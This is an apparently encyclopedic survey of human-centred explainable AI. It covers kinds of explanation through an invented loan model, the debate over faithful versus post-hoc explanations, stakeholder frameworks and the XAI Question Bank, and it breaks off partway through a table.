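# Human-centred explainable AI: designing explanations for different groups of people

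## What is human-centred explainable AI?

Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods and designs that make an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. Human-centred explainable AI is an approach within that field. Its researchers start with the people who need to understand a system, such as a loan officer who uses its scores or a rejected applicant, and judge an explanation by what those people can then understand or do. The approach developed mainly in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems, and draws heavily on psychology and philosophy.

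### Why an accurate model can be unreadable

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the outputs match known examples. Developers can measure its accuracy by comparing its outputs with what really happened, without following the calculation that produced them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the whole difficulty of following that calculation to ordinary training, which rewards prediction but does not tie it to intermediate quantities that mean something to a person. An engineer can look up every setting of a large neural network and still not know why it classified a particular X-ray as pneumonia.

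High accuracy can also hide a bad reason for a model's predictions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recounts how Zech and colleagues found that their medical network relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the equipment rather than the patient's condition. Testing the network on images from the same machines would not expose this shortcut, but the network might make more errors if a hospital bought new machines.

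A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because a company keeps it secret, and Rudin calls both kinds "black boxes". COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it.

Developers who want people to understand a model can choose a directly interpretable one, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a weighted sum, whose workings a person can read. Or they can keep an opaque model, which people cannot read directly, and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of it.

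### The basic kinds of explanation

Take an invented lender that predicts repayment with a weighted sum. The sum gives the log-odds of repayment, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default:

log-odds = 0.5 + 0.04 × (income in thousands − 40) − 0.06 × (debt ratio in % − 30) − 0.8 × (missed payments)

The lender approves a loan when the score is 0 or above, meaning that repayment is at least as likely as default. An applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 30% and no missed payments scores 0.5 and gets the loan. A second applicant has an income of 35,000, a debt ratio of 45% and one missed payment.

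| Part of the sum | Applicant's value | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | +0.5 |
| Income (thousands) | 35 | 0.04 × (35 − 40) | −0.2 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 45 | −0.06 × (45 − 30) | −0.9 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 × 1 | −0.8 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.4** |

A log-odds of −1.4 corresponds to a repayment probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.4), or about 0.20, and the lender refuses.

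A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, as the formula does here. A local explanation explains one output. The table is a local explanation, and also a feature attribution, which states how much each input contributed to an output. An example-based explanation uses similar cases. For instance, the lender might show the applicant a past borrower with similar figures who received the same answer. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. If this applicant's debt ratio had been 21% and everything else had stayed the same, the applicant would have scored 0.04 and received the loan.

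Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe the common techniques for explaining opaque models, nearly all of which give approximate explanations. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one case, records the model's output for each, and fits a small weighted sum to the results. The weights estimate how much each input contributed to the output. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs, using a formula from cooperative game theory. To explain the model's overall behaviour, developers can train a small, readable model to imitate it.

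Even the exact attribution in the table depends on a choice, because the contributions are measured against reference values of 40 and 30. If we rewrite the formula around a debt ratio of 40% instead of 30%, and lower the starting value to −0.1 to compensate, every prediction stays the same. But the debt ratio now contributes −0.3, and the missed payment becomes the main reason for the refusal. The formula alone does not determine which comparison matters to the applicant.

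### How the human-centred agenda arose

Research on explaining AI predates the current wave of machine learning. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the first burst of work to more than three decades earlier, when it focused on expert systems, programs that used rules to reason like a human specialist. The research then slowed, but it revived in the 2010s as people grew uneasy about models they could not understand and DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded new work.

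Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, feared that the revival of explainable AI would repeat an old mistake in software design. The designer Alan Cooper had complained that programmers write software for themselves, which he compared to inmates running an asylum. Miller and his colleagues argued that most AI researchers were likewise building explanations for themselves, although the people who know a model best are poorly placed to judge what a layperson can use. They checked 17 papers on explainable AI from the reading list of a 2017 workshop. Eleven cited no research on how people explain things to one another, only one based its algorithm on such research, and few reported tests with people. This is limited evidence about the field, since they only did what they call a light scan, and researchers had compiled the list from one another's suggestions. They also did not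 think a low score made a paper bad. The paper that introduced LIME scored zero for its use of social science, but they praised it because the researchers had worked out what people need through their own experiments.

The positive half of the argument comes from Miller's review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His first conclusion is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil, and people often leave it unstated. Miller and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who opened a window because he was hot. This doesn't answer a listener who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either action. The answer to the refused applicant's "why?" also depends on the foil. Income is irrelevant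 if she means "why me and not my colleague on the same salary?", but if she means "why now, when you lent to me last year?", the answer may be the payment she has missed since. A foil can also make the explainer's job easier, because only the differences between the two cases need explaining.

People also almost never expect an explanation to include every cause. They select one or two, and tend to favour causes that are abnormal, recent or under somebody's control. Statistical generalisations do not satisfy them well unless they come with a cause. Explanation is also social. A speaker fits an explanation to what the listener seems to believe already, and both expect each other to follow the ordinary rules of conversation, such as saying only what is relevant and no more than is needed.

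All this describes how people explain things to each other, but that alone is not a reason for software to copy them. Miller calls some of these habits biases. In one line of experiments that Miller and colleagues cite, people disproportionately preferred simple explanations to more probable ones. A designer who caters to that preference could produce explanations that people like but that are wrong.

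Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, named the agenda and posed its standing question, "explainable to whom?" Their argument draws on their work with *Frogger*, a computer game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. They had trained a software agent to play it and wanted plain-English reasons for its moves. So they recorded people thinking aloud while playing and trained a neural network to turn a game position and a move into the kind of remark a player might make. The first version drew on 225 remarks from 12 players, and 53 viewers ranked its output as more satisfying than two alternatives. The second drew on more than 2,000 remarks from 60 players and came in two styles, one using only the 7-by-7 patch of the screen that the agent used and the other using the entire screen.

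Viewers who knew nothing about how the agent worked could still describe the difference between the styles. Where the context allowed, they preferred the more detailed remarks, which let them form a stable mental model of the agent, meaning their own picture of how it works and when it fails. Ehsan and Riedl conclude that technical progress and knowledge of the audience advance each other. However, the more detailed full-screen explanations were less closely tied to the agent's decisions, because they could mention trucks and logs that had played no part in them.

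Ehsan and Riedl argue for a "reflective sociotechnical" approach. "Sociotechnical" means that the people and organisations around a system count as part of it. "Reflective" comes from the AI researcher Phil Agre, who urged technical fields to name their core assumptions, notice what those assumptions neglect, and build something centred on it. One such assumption in explainable AI is that explainability is a property of the model. Another is that a good explanation makes the user accept the output. Ehsan and Riedl examine the second assumption using the example of a hospital where software decides the order in which radiologists read their cases. A bad ordering could leave an emergency patient waiting, so an explanation that raises some doubt might help the radiologists more than one that persuades them to agree. To find out, designers would have to work with the radiologists on the radiologists'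 own terms and timetable, which is slow and expensive. The approach raises good questions but doesn't provide a way to test when a system has answered them.

A community formed around the agenda at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2021) set out the first workshop. Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues organised the fifth, described in *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2025), and by then the topics included audits and language-model benchmarks.

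Liao and Varshney state the central claim most directly, that explainability depends on how the recipient perceives and understands an explanation and is not intrinsic to a model. It therefore depends on what that person already knows and wants to do. Fully disclosing how a model works does not guarantee that the reader will understand it. The loan formula, for example, is completely open, but an applicant who has never met a logarithm learns little from it. If they are right, no lender can certify a model as explainable once and for all. A lender can only show that particular people understood a particular explanation well enough for some purpose.

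According to Liao and Varshney, human-centred work should do three things. It should guide developers to choose among the many existing techniques according to people's needs, use studies with real users to find where those techniques fail, and draw on theories of how people think to develop new techniques and designs. They consider the third the least developed.

### Explanation beyond the model

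Some of what a person needs to know about a recommendation is not in the model. In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues proposed adding "social transparency", a record of who did what with the system's earlier recommendations, when, and why. They developed the idea in four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, then interviewed 29 users and practitioners about an imagined sales tool. Each participant played a salesperson and named a price after the tool recommended $100 and showed the factors behind it. The interviewer then revealed what three of the salesperson's colleagues had done with earlier recommendations, including a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

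The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, with 26 of the 29 going lower, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. Ehsan and colleagues say they did not design the study to measure effects. It had no comparison group, and since there was no correct price, nobody can tell whether the decisions improved. A director's discount would naturally lower prices. The interviews are more informative than the averages. Several participants said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more. One security analyst explained that people fear looking foolish for following a machine blindly, and that a colleague's similar choice spreads the risk. The same analyst warned that an employer inclined to surveillance could use such a record for other purposes. Past choices can also mislead people who follow a senior colleague or the crowd without asking whether the cases are alike.

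In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, published in The Gradient, Ehsan describes a company that built an accurate system to help analysts tidy up firewall settings. The system came with technical explanations, but almost nobody used it. Managers assumed they needed a better model, but Ehsan's interviews and observation suggested that the analysts were reluctant because they would face the consequences if the system was wrong and had no legitimate way to contest its advice. He reports that use rose steeply after the company added a form of social transparency, but he gives no figures, and he had proposed the change himself as a consultant.

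Ehsan and colleagues count any answer to a why-question as an explanation, so a record of co-workers' experience with an AI system qualifies if it helps answer "why should I follow this advice?" *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that this broad definition is useful for language models, because such a record works even when nobody can inspect the model's inner workings. But a history of satisfied co-workers could also lead people to accept a model with a serious fault that none of them noticed.

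### Must an explanation be faithful first?

That danger is closely related to the main objection to the agenda. Critics hold that faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, has to come before any question of audience. Rudin, the strictest of these critics, argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would simply be the model, so nobody would need the original. She concludes that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, and that even if it agrees with the model nine times in ten, the reader cannot tell which cases are wrong.

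An explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant would then be given a reason that the first model never used. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it inferred from its own approximation that COMPAS depended on race. Other explanations give too little information to be false. In one of her illustrations, a map of the image regions that mattered for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

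Her alternative is to use models that need no separate explanation. She calls it a myth that such readable models predict less well, at least for data whose columns have a natural meaning. On records from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found mistakes in the data and improved performance by more than that. She suggests a law against black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

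Readable models also let people use information that is missing from the data. Suppose the loan officer learns that the missed payment was the bank's error. The officer can remove the −0.8 from the formula, get −0.6, and see that the loan would still be refused because of the debt ratio. Nobody could reliably make that correction from a post-hoc summary.

Liao and Varshney accept that approximations can be unfaithful, and they hold developers responsible for disclosing this. They defend approximations on the pragmatic grounds that a rough rule takes less effort and may be enough for someone who only wants to anticipate the next output, though someone diagnosing a fault needs the true chain of causes. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a related case for science, where researchers can treat an approximate explanation as a hypothesis about nature and test it. But Oh limits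 the defence to openly accessible predictive models used within a scientific process that checks explanations. The argument does little for a refused applicant, who cannot test an explanation this way.

A stronger reply is that for many systems, nobody knows how to build an interpretable alternative. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), who include Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but grant that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for language models. They argue that explanations usually need to be faithful, but that faithfulness is never enough, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to help anyone. Researchers are also working on language models that are interpretable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* supports the critics of post-hoc methods, arguing that these methods can succeed but that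 standard training does not guarantee it. Even a faithful explanation of one model may be arbitrary, since many different models can predict equally well for different reasons.

Rudin's argument is persuasive for a lender with three well-structured inputs. But the human-centred question remains open, because somebody still has to turn −0.9 into a sentence the applicant can use. The two camps disagree when people like an explanation that does not reflect the decision, as the *Frogger* viewers may have done. In such cases, a designer who asks only about satisfaction will choose badly.

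### Where the agenda stands

AI systems have changed faster than the methods for explaining them. The sixth CHI workshop, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2026), took up AI agents, which plan many steps and use tools with real consequences. Users need to know what chain of actions a request could set off, and the organisers concede that even their own broadened frameworks do not handle this well. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) calls for similar attention to chatbots, where timing, tone and the repair of misunderstandings affect how people take an explanation.

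The field's basic terms remain unsettled. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on user studies and found that researchers used "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably and had no shared working definition. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) asked 14 people in education and medicine what they would do with the information they were given. Their answers linked 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Because the sample was small, these links are useful mainly as hypotheses.

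Machine-learning researchers have adopted less of this. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The percentages are approximate, because the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. The count also leaves out human–computer interaction conferences, where studies with people are more common. The group also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Three-quarters had found them at least moderately helpful, though enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. More had chosen a method because it was easy to implement than because rigorous research supported it. And 44% reported trouble explaining the results to end users, which Moshkovitz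 and colleagues attributed to explanations not being designed for a particular audience.

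## Who needs explanations, and how do their needs differ?

Researchers use "stakeholder" to mean anyone who builds, checks, uses or oversees an AI system, or whose life it affects. Liao and Varshney sort stakeholders into five groups by what they want explanations for. The table applies their list to the invented lender, whose model predicts repayment from income, debt ratio and missed payments.

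| Group | What they must decide | What they usually know | What they might ask about the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether the model works as intended, and what to fix | Statistics and code, less about lending | For which applicants does it predict worst? Should a fifth missed payment cost as much as the first? |
| Managers | Whether to adopt the model, and for which loans | The business, its costs and its legal risks | Would it have reduced defaults among our own customers last year? |
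| End users (loan officers) | Whether to follow a score or overrule it | Lending, and sometimes the applicant | Why did she score −1.4, and what did the model leave out? |
| Affected people (applicants) | Whether to accept a refusal, contest it or change something | Their own finances and history | What would I have to change? Is the missed payment even correct? |
| Regulators and auditors | Whether the lender may go on using the model | The rules, and how other lenders behave | Do equally reliable borrowers from different social groups get different scores? |

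Some of these questions can be answered by reading the formula. Every missed payment lowers the score by 0.8, so the fifth counts exactly as much as the first, and a developer who disagrees can change the model. The refused applicant can get more than one answer from it. Instead of cutting her debt ratio to 21%, she could double her income to 70,000. Both answers are correct, and she knows better than the lender whether either change is possible. But the formula isn't enough to answer the manager or the auditor, because they are asking about who applied and who repaid. It also doesn't show whether the bank recorded the missed payment correctly.

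### Three ways of dividing people

Most lists divide people by role, as Liao and Varshney's does. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) use four roles: developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors and compliance officers, and subjects such as patients and customers. They rate developers as having a lot of technical knowledge but little knowledge of the field where the system will be used, and operators as the reverse. They rate validators as having a moderate amount of both kinds of knowledge, and subjects as having little of either.

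Dhar and colleagues think global explanations suit developers and validators, who care about the model's general behaviour, while local ones suit operators and subjects, who care about a single case. They assign developers techniques that trace a network's internal workings, and assign everyone else counterfactuals.

Such a short list is easy to use, but the manager who decides whether to buy the system has no obvious place on it. The low rating for subjects is also questionable, because someone who has had diabetes for 20 years knows things about living with it that her doctor does not. Dhar and colleagues offer the matching as guidance and illustrate it with an imagined case, so it still needs testing with people. *Explainable AI: Roles and Stakeholders, Desirements and Challenges* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes a demonstration that IBM built on the same principle. The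 demonstration has separate interfaces for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist, which show information ranging from similar past cases to large-scale views of the data.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that lists of roles conflate what people know with what they need. The common label "consumer" of a model, for example, covers both doctors and patients, whose medical knowledge differs so much that they probably need different explanations. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without having a developer's training. Suresh and colleagues also reject novice-to-expert scales because these ignore what people learn from experience.

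One framework describes people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theories learned through long education), instrumental (how to use the tools, learned through practice) or personal (lived experience and values). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the "milieu", the framework's term for the physical and social surroundings in which a person encounters the system. A loan officer may have instrumental knowledge of lending but none of machine learning. An applicant with a criminal record has personal knowledge of how hard it is for former prisoners to find work.

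The milieu matters because a loan decision can have causes that the data doesn't show. Suresh and colleagues give the example of redlining, the US practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because Black people lived there. They consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it mentions disparities in the data but not the policies that produced them.

They divide needs into three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, to understand the model and to trust it. Below these are seven objectives:

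- debug or improve the model
- make sure that it complies with rules
- decide how to act on an output
- justify that action to somebody else
- find out how the system uses one's data
- learn about the subject itself
- contest a decision

The lowest level consists of specific tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. The loan officer might check how reliable the −1.4 is before following it, and the applicant might do the same to contest it.

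To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues used it to classify 58 papers about explanation systems or their users. It could describe the people in all of them. The classification also showed that researchers had neglected people with personal knowledge of machine learning, who appeared in only two papers, compared with 23 for instrumental knowledge and 15 for formal knowledge. This exercise does not show that designers who use the framework produce better explanations. The framework is also harder to use than a list of roles, because its nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 pairings, and one person can fit many of them.

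In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) draw on more than 100 publications to list nearly 30 interests that an explanation should serve, which they call desiderata. They match these to users, developers, affected parties, regulators and "deployers", who decide where to use a system. For example, users want usability and to be able to adjust their trust to the system's real quality, while affected parties want fairness. In their model, an explanation succeeds if it improves a person's understanding and this understanding helps to satisfy the interest in question.

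Langer and colleagues distinguish two senses in which an interest can be satisfied. A loan applicant's interest in fairness is satisfied in the substantial sense if the model is fair, and in the epistemic sense if she can tell whether it is fair. An explanation can directly provide only epistemic satisfaction, so if she learns that a rule is unfair, someone still has to change it. For other interests the two senses nearly coincide. For example, a loan officer who understands a score better can also decide more independently.

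Langer and colleagues had little evidence for how they matched interests to groups. Where a publication did not specify who held an interest, they assigned it to a group themselves, mostly by common sense. Most of the publications also merely asserted that explanations would help. Of the 34 they cite for fairness, 31 reported no empirical test.

A lender could use a list of roles to decide whom to consult, Suresh and colleagues' framework to decide what to ask them, and the interests Langer and colleagues describe to judge the resulting explanations. But roles can guide the design of explanations only if people's needs are similar within a role and differ between roles.

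### Who received explanations in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), an early study of how organisations used explanation methods, found that most explanations stayed within the technical team, where machine-learning engineers used them to debug their own models. The researchers interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest discussed how their organisations used them. Of the eight deployed uses the paper lists, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

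One company explained credit-risk models for financial institutions. Risk analysts checked the feature attributions before launch and loan officers could see them, but the company had not yet managed to offer them to applicants as reasons. An insurance organisation wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow. When it did finish, it often picked out highly unusual drivers who affected everyone's premium.

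The interviewees gave other reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Organisations treated their own experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation, and the computed explanations often differed from it, partly because models had learned correlations with no causal basis. An engineer can investigate such a difference, but it would only confuse a customer. Counterfactuals could recommend changes that nobody could make. Organisations also lacked a way to decide what they wanted an explanation for. Executives considered explainability necessary to meet their organisation's AI principles, but it sometimes became a formality.

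These interviews are now seven years old. Most of the organisations that discussed their use of explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they may have cared more about the subject than other organisations usually do. Newer evidence is narrower but suggests the gap persists. Many practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had trouble explaining results to end users. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025), in *Clinicians' Voice*, argue that most research on explainable AI still lacks input from end users, which limits its practical value.

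### What people in different roles say they want

Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals to learn what different stakeholders wanted. The interviewees, whom the researchers found through their own contacts, all had experience of building or using AI or autonomous systems, and included former members of the military, government scientists and independent consultants. All were at least mid-career and had postgraduate degrees, and 16 were men. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and followed seven prepared questions about the systems people relied on, how others had explained those systems to them, and what more they needed to know. The researchers used the interviews to produce a "Stakeholder Playbook", which lists what people in each role want explained, whom they need to be able to reach, and what developers should be careful about.

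The researchers had expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting, but only about half of the participants expressed any interest. One had never fully understood a system but had worked with it long enough to trust it. Others wanted much more than they had received. Six participants sometimes wanted detailed technical accounts, although developers often assume that end users cannot follow them. Five complained that the explanations they got always had the wrong level of detail.

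Participants asked about data more often than about a model's inner workings. They wanted to know what data the developers had used for training, whether it resembled the participants' own data, and how the system behaved in unusual cases. Many preferred to find out by changing an input to see what happened. They also wanted someone to ask. One participant avoided the salespeople and sat down next to a developer, and on another occasion learned more from a stranger's YouTube video than from anyone at work. The same person had to brief a commander on results and said, "I don't like using something that I can't explain." People in this position need an explanation they can pass on, which is more demanding than one that only has to satisfy them.

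The sample is small and highly educated. Everyone in it built or used AI professionally, so the interviews provide little evidence about affected people. But clinicians have expressed similar wishes. Röber and colleagues describe earlier research by Naiseh and colleagues, in which medical practitioners wanted to know what the training data contained and how recent the model was. The practitioners also worried that AI tools would add to their workload, and wanted more guidance on interpreting explanations. In Röber and colleagues' own interviews, clinicians were generally positive about AI tools but were concerned about how they would fit into their workflow. Organisations had built something rather different, since none of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees reported deploying a global explanation.

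Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do stakeholder needs differ?*, found clearer differences between roles. They used health management scenarios to study what clinicians and patients wanted from explanations. The two groups sought explanations for different reasons and so had different requirements. The researchers designed an interface for each group, and the groups' choices and comments supported the designs.

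This is good evidence that a hospital should not give clinicians and patients the same screen, but weaker evidence that role causes the difference, since the two groups also differ in medical knowledge and in what is at stake for them. People can also prefer an interface without understanding the AI any better. Kim and colleagues' result is compatible with Hoffman and colleagues' finding that people in different roles often share needs. Hoffman and colleagues spoke to professionals who had moved between neighbouring jobs, while Kim and colleagues compared people on opposite sides of a consultation. Knowing someone's role is probably more useful to a designer when the roles are far apart.

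### How background changes the reading of an explanation

Two people can also interpret the same explanation differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in plain English, another only announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the algorithm's estimates of how good each possible move was. Participants ranked the robots on confidence, intelligence, friendliness, understandability and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

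Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, but they disagreed about the other two. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet judged the robot that gave numbers more intelligent. They took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work, and many believed they could use them to diagnose faults. Only a few worked out roughly what the numbers meant, and even with correct labels, they could not have learned from the numbers why the algorithm rated one move above another.

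The online workers ranked the announcements above the numbers on everything except intelligence. They liked the confirmation that the robot was doing what it said it would. Some also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't follow them.

So having some training in AI did not stop people from reading too much into numbers, and may have encouraged it. A developer who finds the loan model's table of contributions convincing is therefore a poor judge of how an applicant will read it. The experiment is limited because students and online workers differ in more than their knowledge of AI, and because the rankings recorded people's impressions of a fictional rescue rather than their decisions.

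Although background can matter, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, found little support for tailoring explanations to each individual. They asked 149 online participants to check comments that an AI system had classified as toxic or non-toxic. The system highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each classification. The researchers recorded each participant's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits, and looked for links with engagement, trust, and both perceived and actual understanding. Only age and the personality trait openness were related to any of these, and only to actual understanding. Experience with AI made no detectable difference.

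The two experiments were designed to answer different questions. Ehsan and colleagues chose groups at opposite extremes and had them compare several kinds of explanation, whereas Nimmo and colleagues gave one kind to members of the public who all had the same task. Nobody in the second experiment received a tailored explanation, so its results cannot rule out that tailoring would help. But they give designers a reason to find out what people are trying to do before measuring their personalities.

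### Why a role predicts needs imperfectly

One difficulty is that people rarely have just one role. At least 16 of Hoffman and colleagues' 18 participants had experience of more than one, and four who described themselves as end users mainly did other work at the time. Dhar and colleagues point out that developers become validators when they audit a model. At a small lender, the same manager might buy the loan model and use it to decide on applications. She would need evidence about last year's defaults for the purchase and an explanation of individual scores for the decisions.

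A person's needs can also change while their role stays the same. In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor starting to use a tool that estimates patients' risks wants an overview of the system, but when she treats a patient she wants the reasoning behind that patient's estimate. A loan officer might first ask where the model tends to fail and, after six months, want explanations only for scores that surprise her. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that explaining is never finished, because some systems keep learning and people's trust in them remains tentative.

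People in different roles often share a goal. Debugging is usually listed as a developer's task, but Suresh and colleagues note that people without technical training may be the ones who notice an error. For example, an applicant may know that her missed payment was the bank's mistake, which no developer would see in the formula. Lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects does. In Hoffman and colleagues' interviews, legal and contracting professionals had similar needs, and end users and policy analysts might both need to understand unusual cases.

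Role lists still help designers notice whom they have forgotten. None of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list served managers, regulators or the people affected by the decisions, and even the crudest role list would have shown that these groups were missing. But designers can only learn what the missing groups need by asking them.

### When groups want different things

A designer may understand every group's needs and still be unable to satisfy them all. A refused loan applicant may want as much detail as possible, while the lender has reasons to reveal little. Competitors could copy the lender's model, applicants could learn to manipulate it, and an explanation could expose information about other customers. Three of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study raised privacy concerns, since people can sometimes use explanations to learn about a model or its training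 data.

This can happen quickly with the loan model. Suppose the lender gives every applicant a full table of contributions. An applicant with an income of 35,000 sees that income contributed −0.2, and another with an income of 45,000 sees +0.2. If they compare tables and know that the model is a weighted sum, they can work out that each extra thousand adds 0.04 and that the reference income is 40,000. If they also differ in debt ratio and missed payments, they can work out the entire formula.

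A counterfactual reveals much less about the model. An applicant who learns exactly what debt ratio would have secured the loan knows one point on the boundary between approval and refusal. But three such points from suitably different applicants would determine the whole boundary of a model this simple, so counterfactuals only make it slower to reconstruct. A model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct.

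The worry about manipulation, and so the case for secrecy, is strongest where people can change an input without changing what it is supposed to predict. Langer and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who asks why she scored badly on a selection test. A full answer could help later candidates to game the test and make it useless. In lending, an applicant who responds to an explanation by paying off debt becomes a safer borrower, which the lender should welcome. But if she moves the debt into a relative's name for a month, her score improves even though she is no more able to repay a loan.

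Langer and colleagues add that some wishes do not deserve to be met, and that ethics and law must help decide which. They give the example of a passenger who wants a self-driving car to put her survival first in an accident. By the same test, the lender may have a legitimate interest in protecting a formula but not in hiding discrimination. Applicants also have some legal rights to an explanation, so the lender cannot decide alone.

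Groups within the same organisation can also disagree. According to Langer and colleagues, people who deploy a system want others to accept it, whereas its users need trust that matches its real quality. An explanation that persuades every loan officer to accept a system could satisfy their manager but leave the officers following bad scores. One of Hoffman and colleagues' participants recalled companies that promoted AI when nobody wanted to discuss its limitations. Yet people who train end users need to know those limitations, including how the system fails and how it can mislead.

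A lender can ease the conflict over secrecy by giving groups different access. The applicant could receive a counterfactual and a chance to correct her records, while an auditor inspects the full formula in confidence. She would then have to trust the auditor. Suresh and colleagues note that trust can develop indirectly, through regulations and standards. Her trust is justified only if the auditor is independent of the lender and checks both the model and the explanations that applicants receive. If the auditor checked only the model, the lender could pass the audit with a fair formula and still give applicants misleading reasons.

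## How do designers turn people's questions into explanations?

A designer who knows that loan officers and applicants need different explanations still has to decide what to explain to each group and how to present it. Both decisions depend on what the people in that group are trying to understand.

### Finding out what people need

Designers can start interviews with a person's job rather than with the AI. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European EXPLAIN Project (2022–2025), lists the questions its interviewers asked about operators in industries such as mining, paper-making and power generation. Many were about the work: what the process is, what could go wrong, which existing systems the operators trusted, and what they found hard to understand.

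Observation can reveal things that people don't think to mention. In a pulp mill, for example, a process change can take several hours to show any effect, so an explanation based only on current sensor readings could miss the cause of a problem. The project's researchers also used work domain analysis, which derives people's tasks from what the plant must do to run safely and efficiently, so it can uncover needs that no operator mentions.

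In participatory design, future users help shape the system. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney describe a participatory method by Eiband and colleagues (2018) that compares two mental models. Designers find out how users think the system works and ask experts how users ought to understand it. The differences show what the system needs to explain.

Suppose a loan officer believes that the lender's model gives long-standing customers higher scores, but an expert knows that it uses only income, debt ratio and missed payments. Designers should therefore state in the interface that how long someone has been a customer does not affect the score. A feature attribution would not make this clear, because it lists only the model's inputs. But comparing officers' beliefs with experts' knowledge depends on what the experts think matters. Experts who think only about the formula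 may not notice that officers also need to know who is responsible for a bad loan.

### The XAI Question Bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) proposed describing people's needs as the questions they ask about a system. They first listed the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce, and wrote questions that each kind could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM who worked on a total of 16 AI products. The designers first recalled what users of their own product had asked, and then saw the written questions as prompts.

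The interviews produced 170 user questions, 124 of which fit the existing categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into five new forms, including questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means and what other people have experienced with the system. The resulting XAI Question Bank has more than 50 questions, most of them in nine categories.

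The table matches each category to explanations that can answer it. The examples use the invented lender, which approves applicants who score 0 or above. Unless otherwise noted, the examples are about the refused applicant, who has a debt ratio of 45% and a score of −1.4.

| Category | What can answer it | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work overall? | Its rules or weights, or those of a simpler model that imitates it | The formula, with its three inputs |
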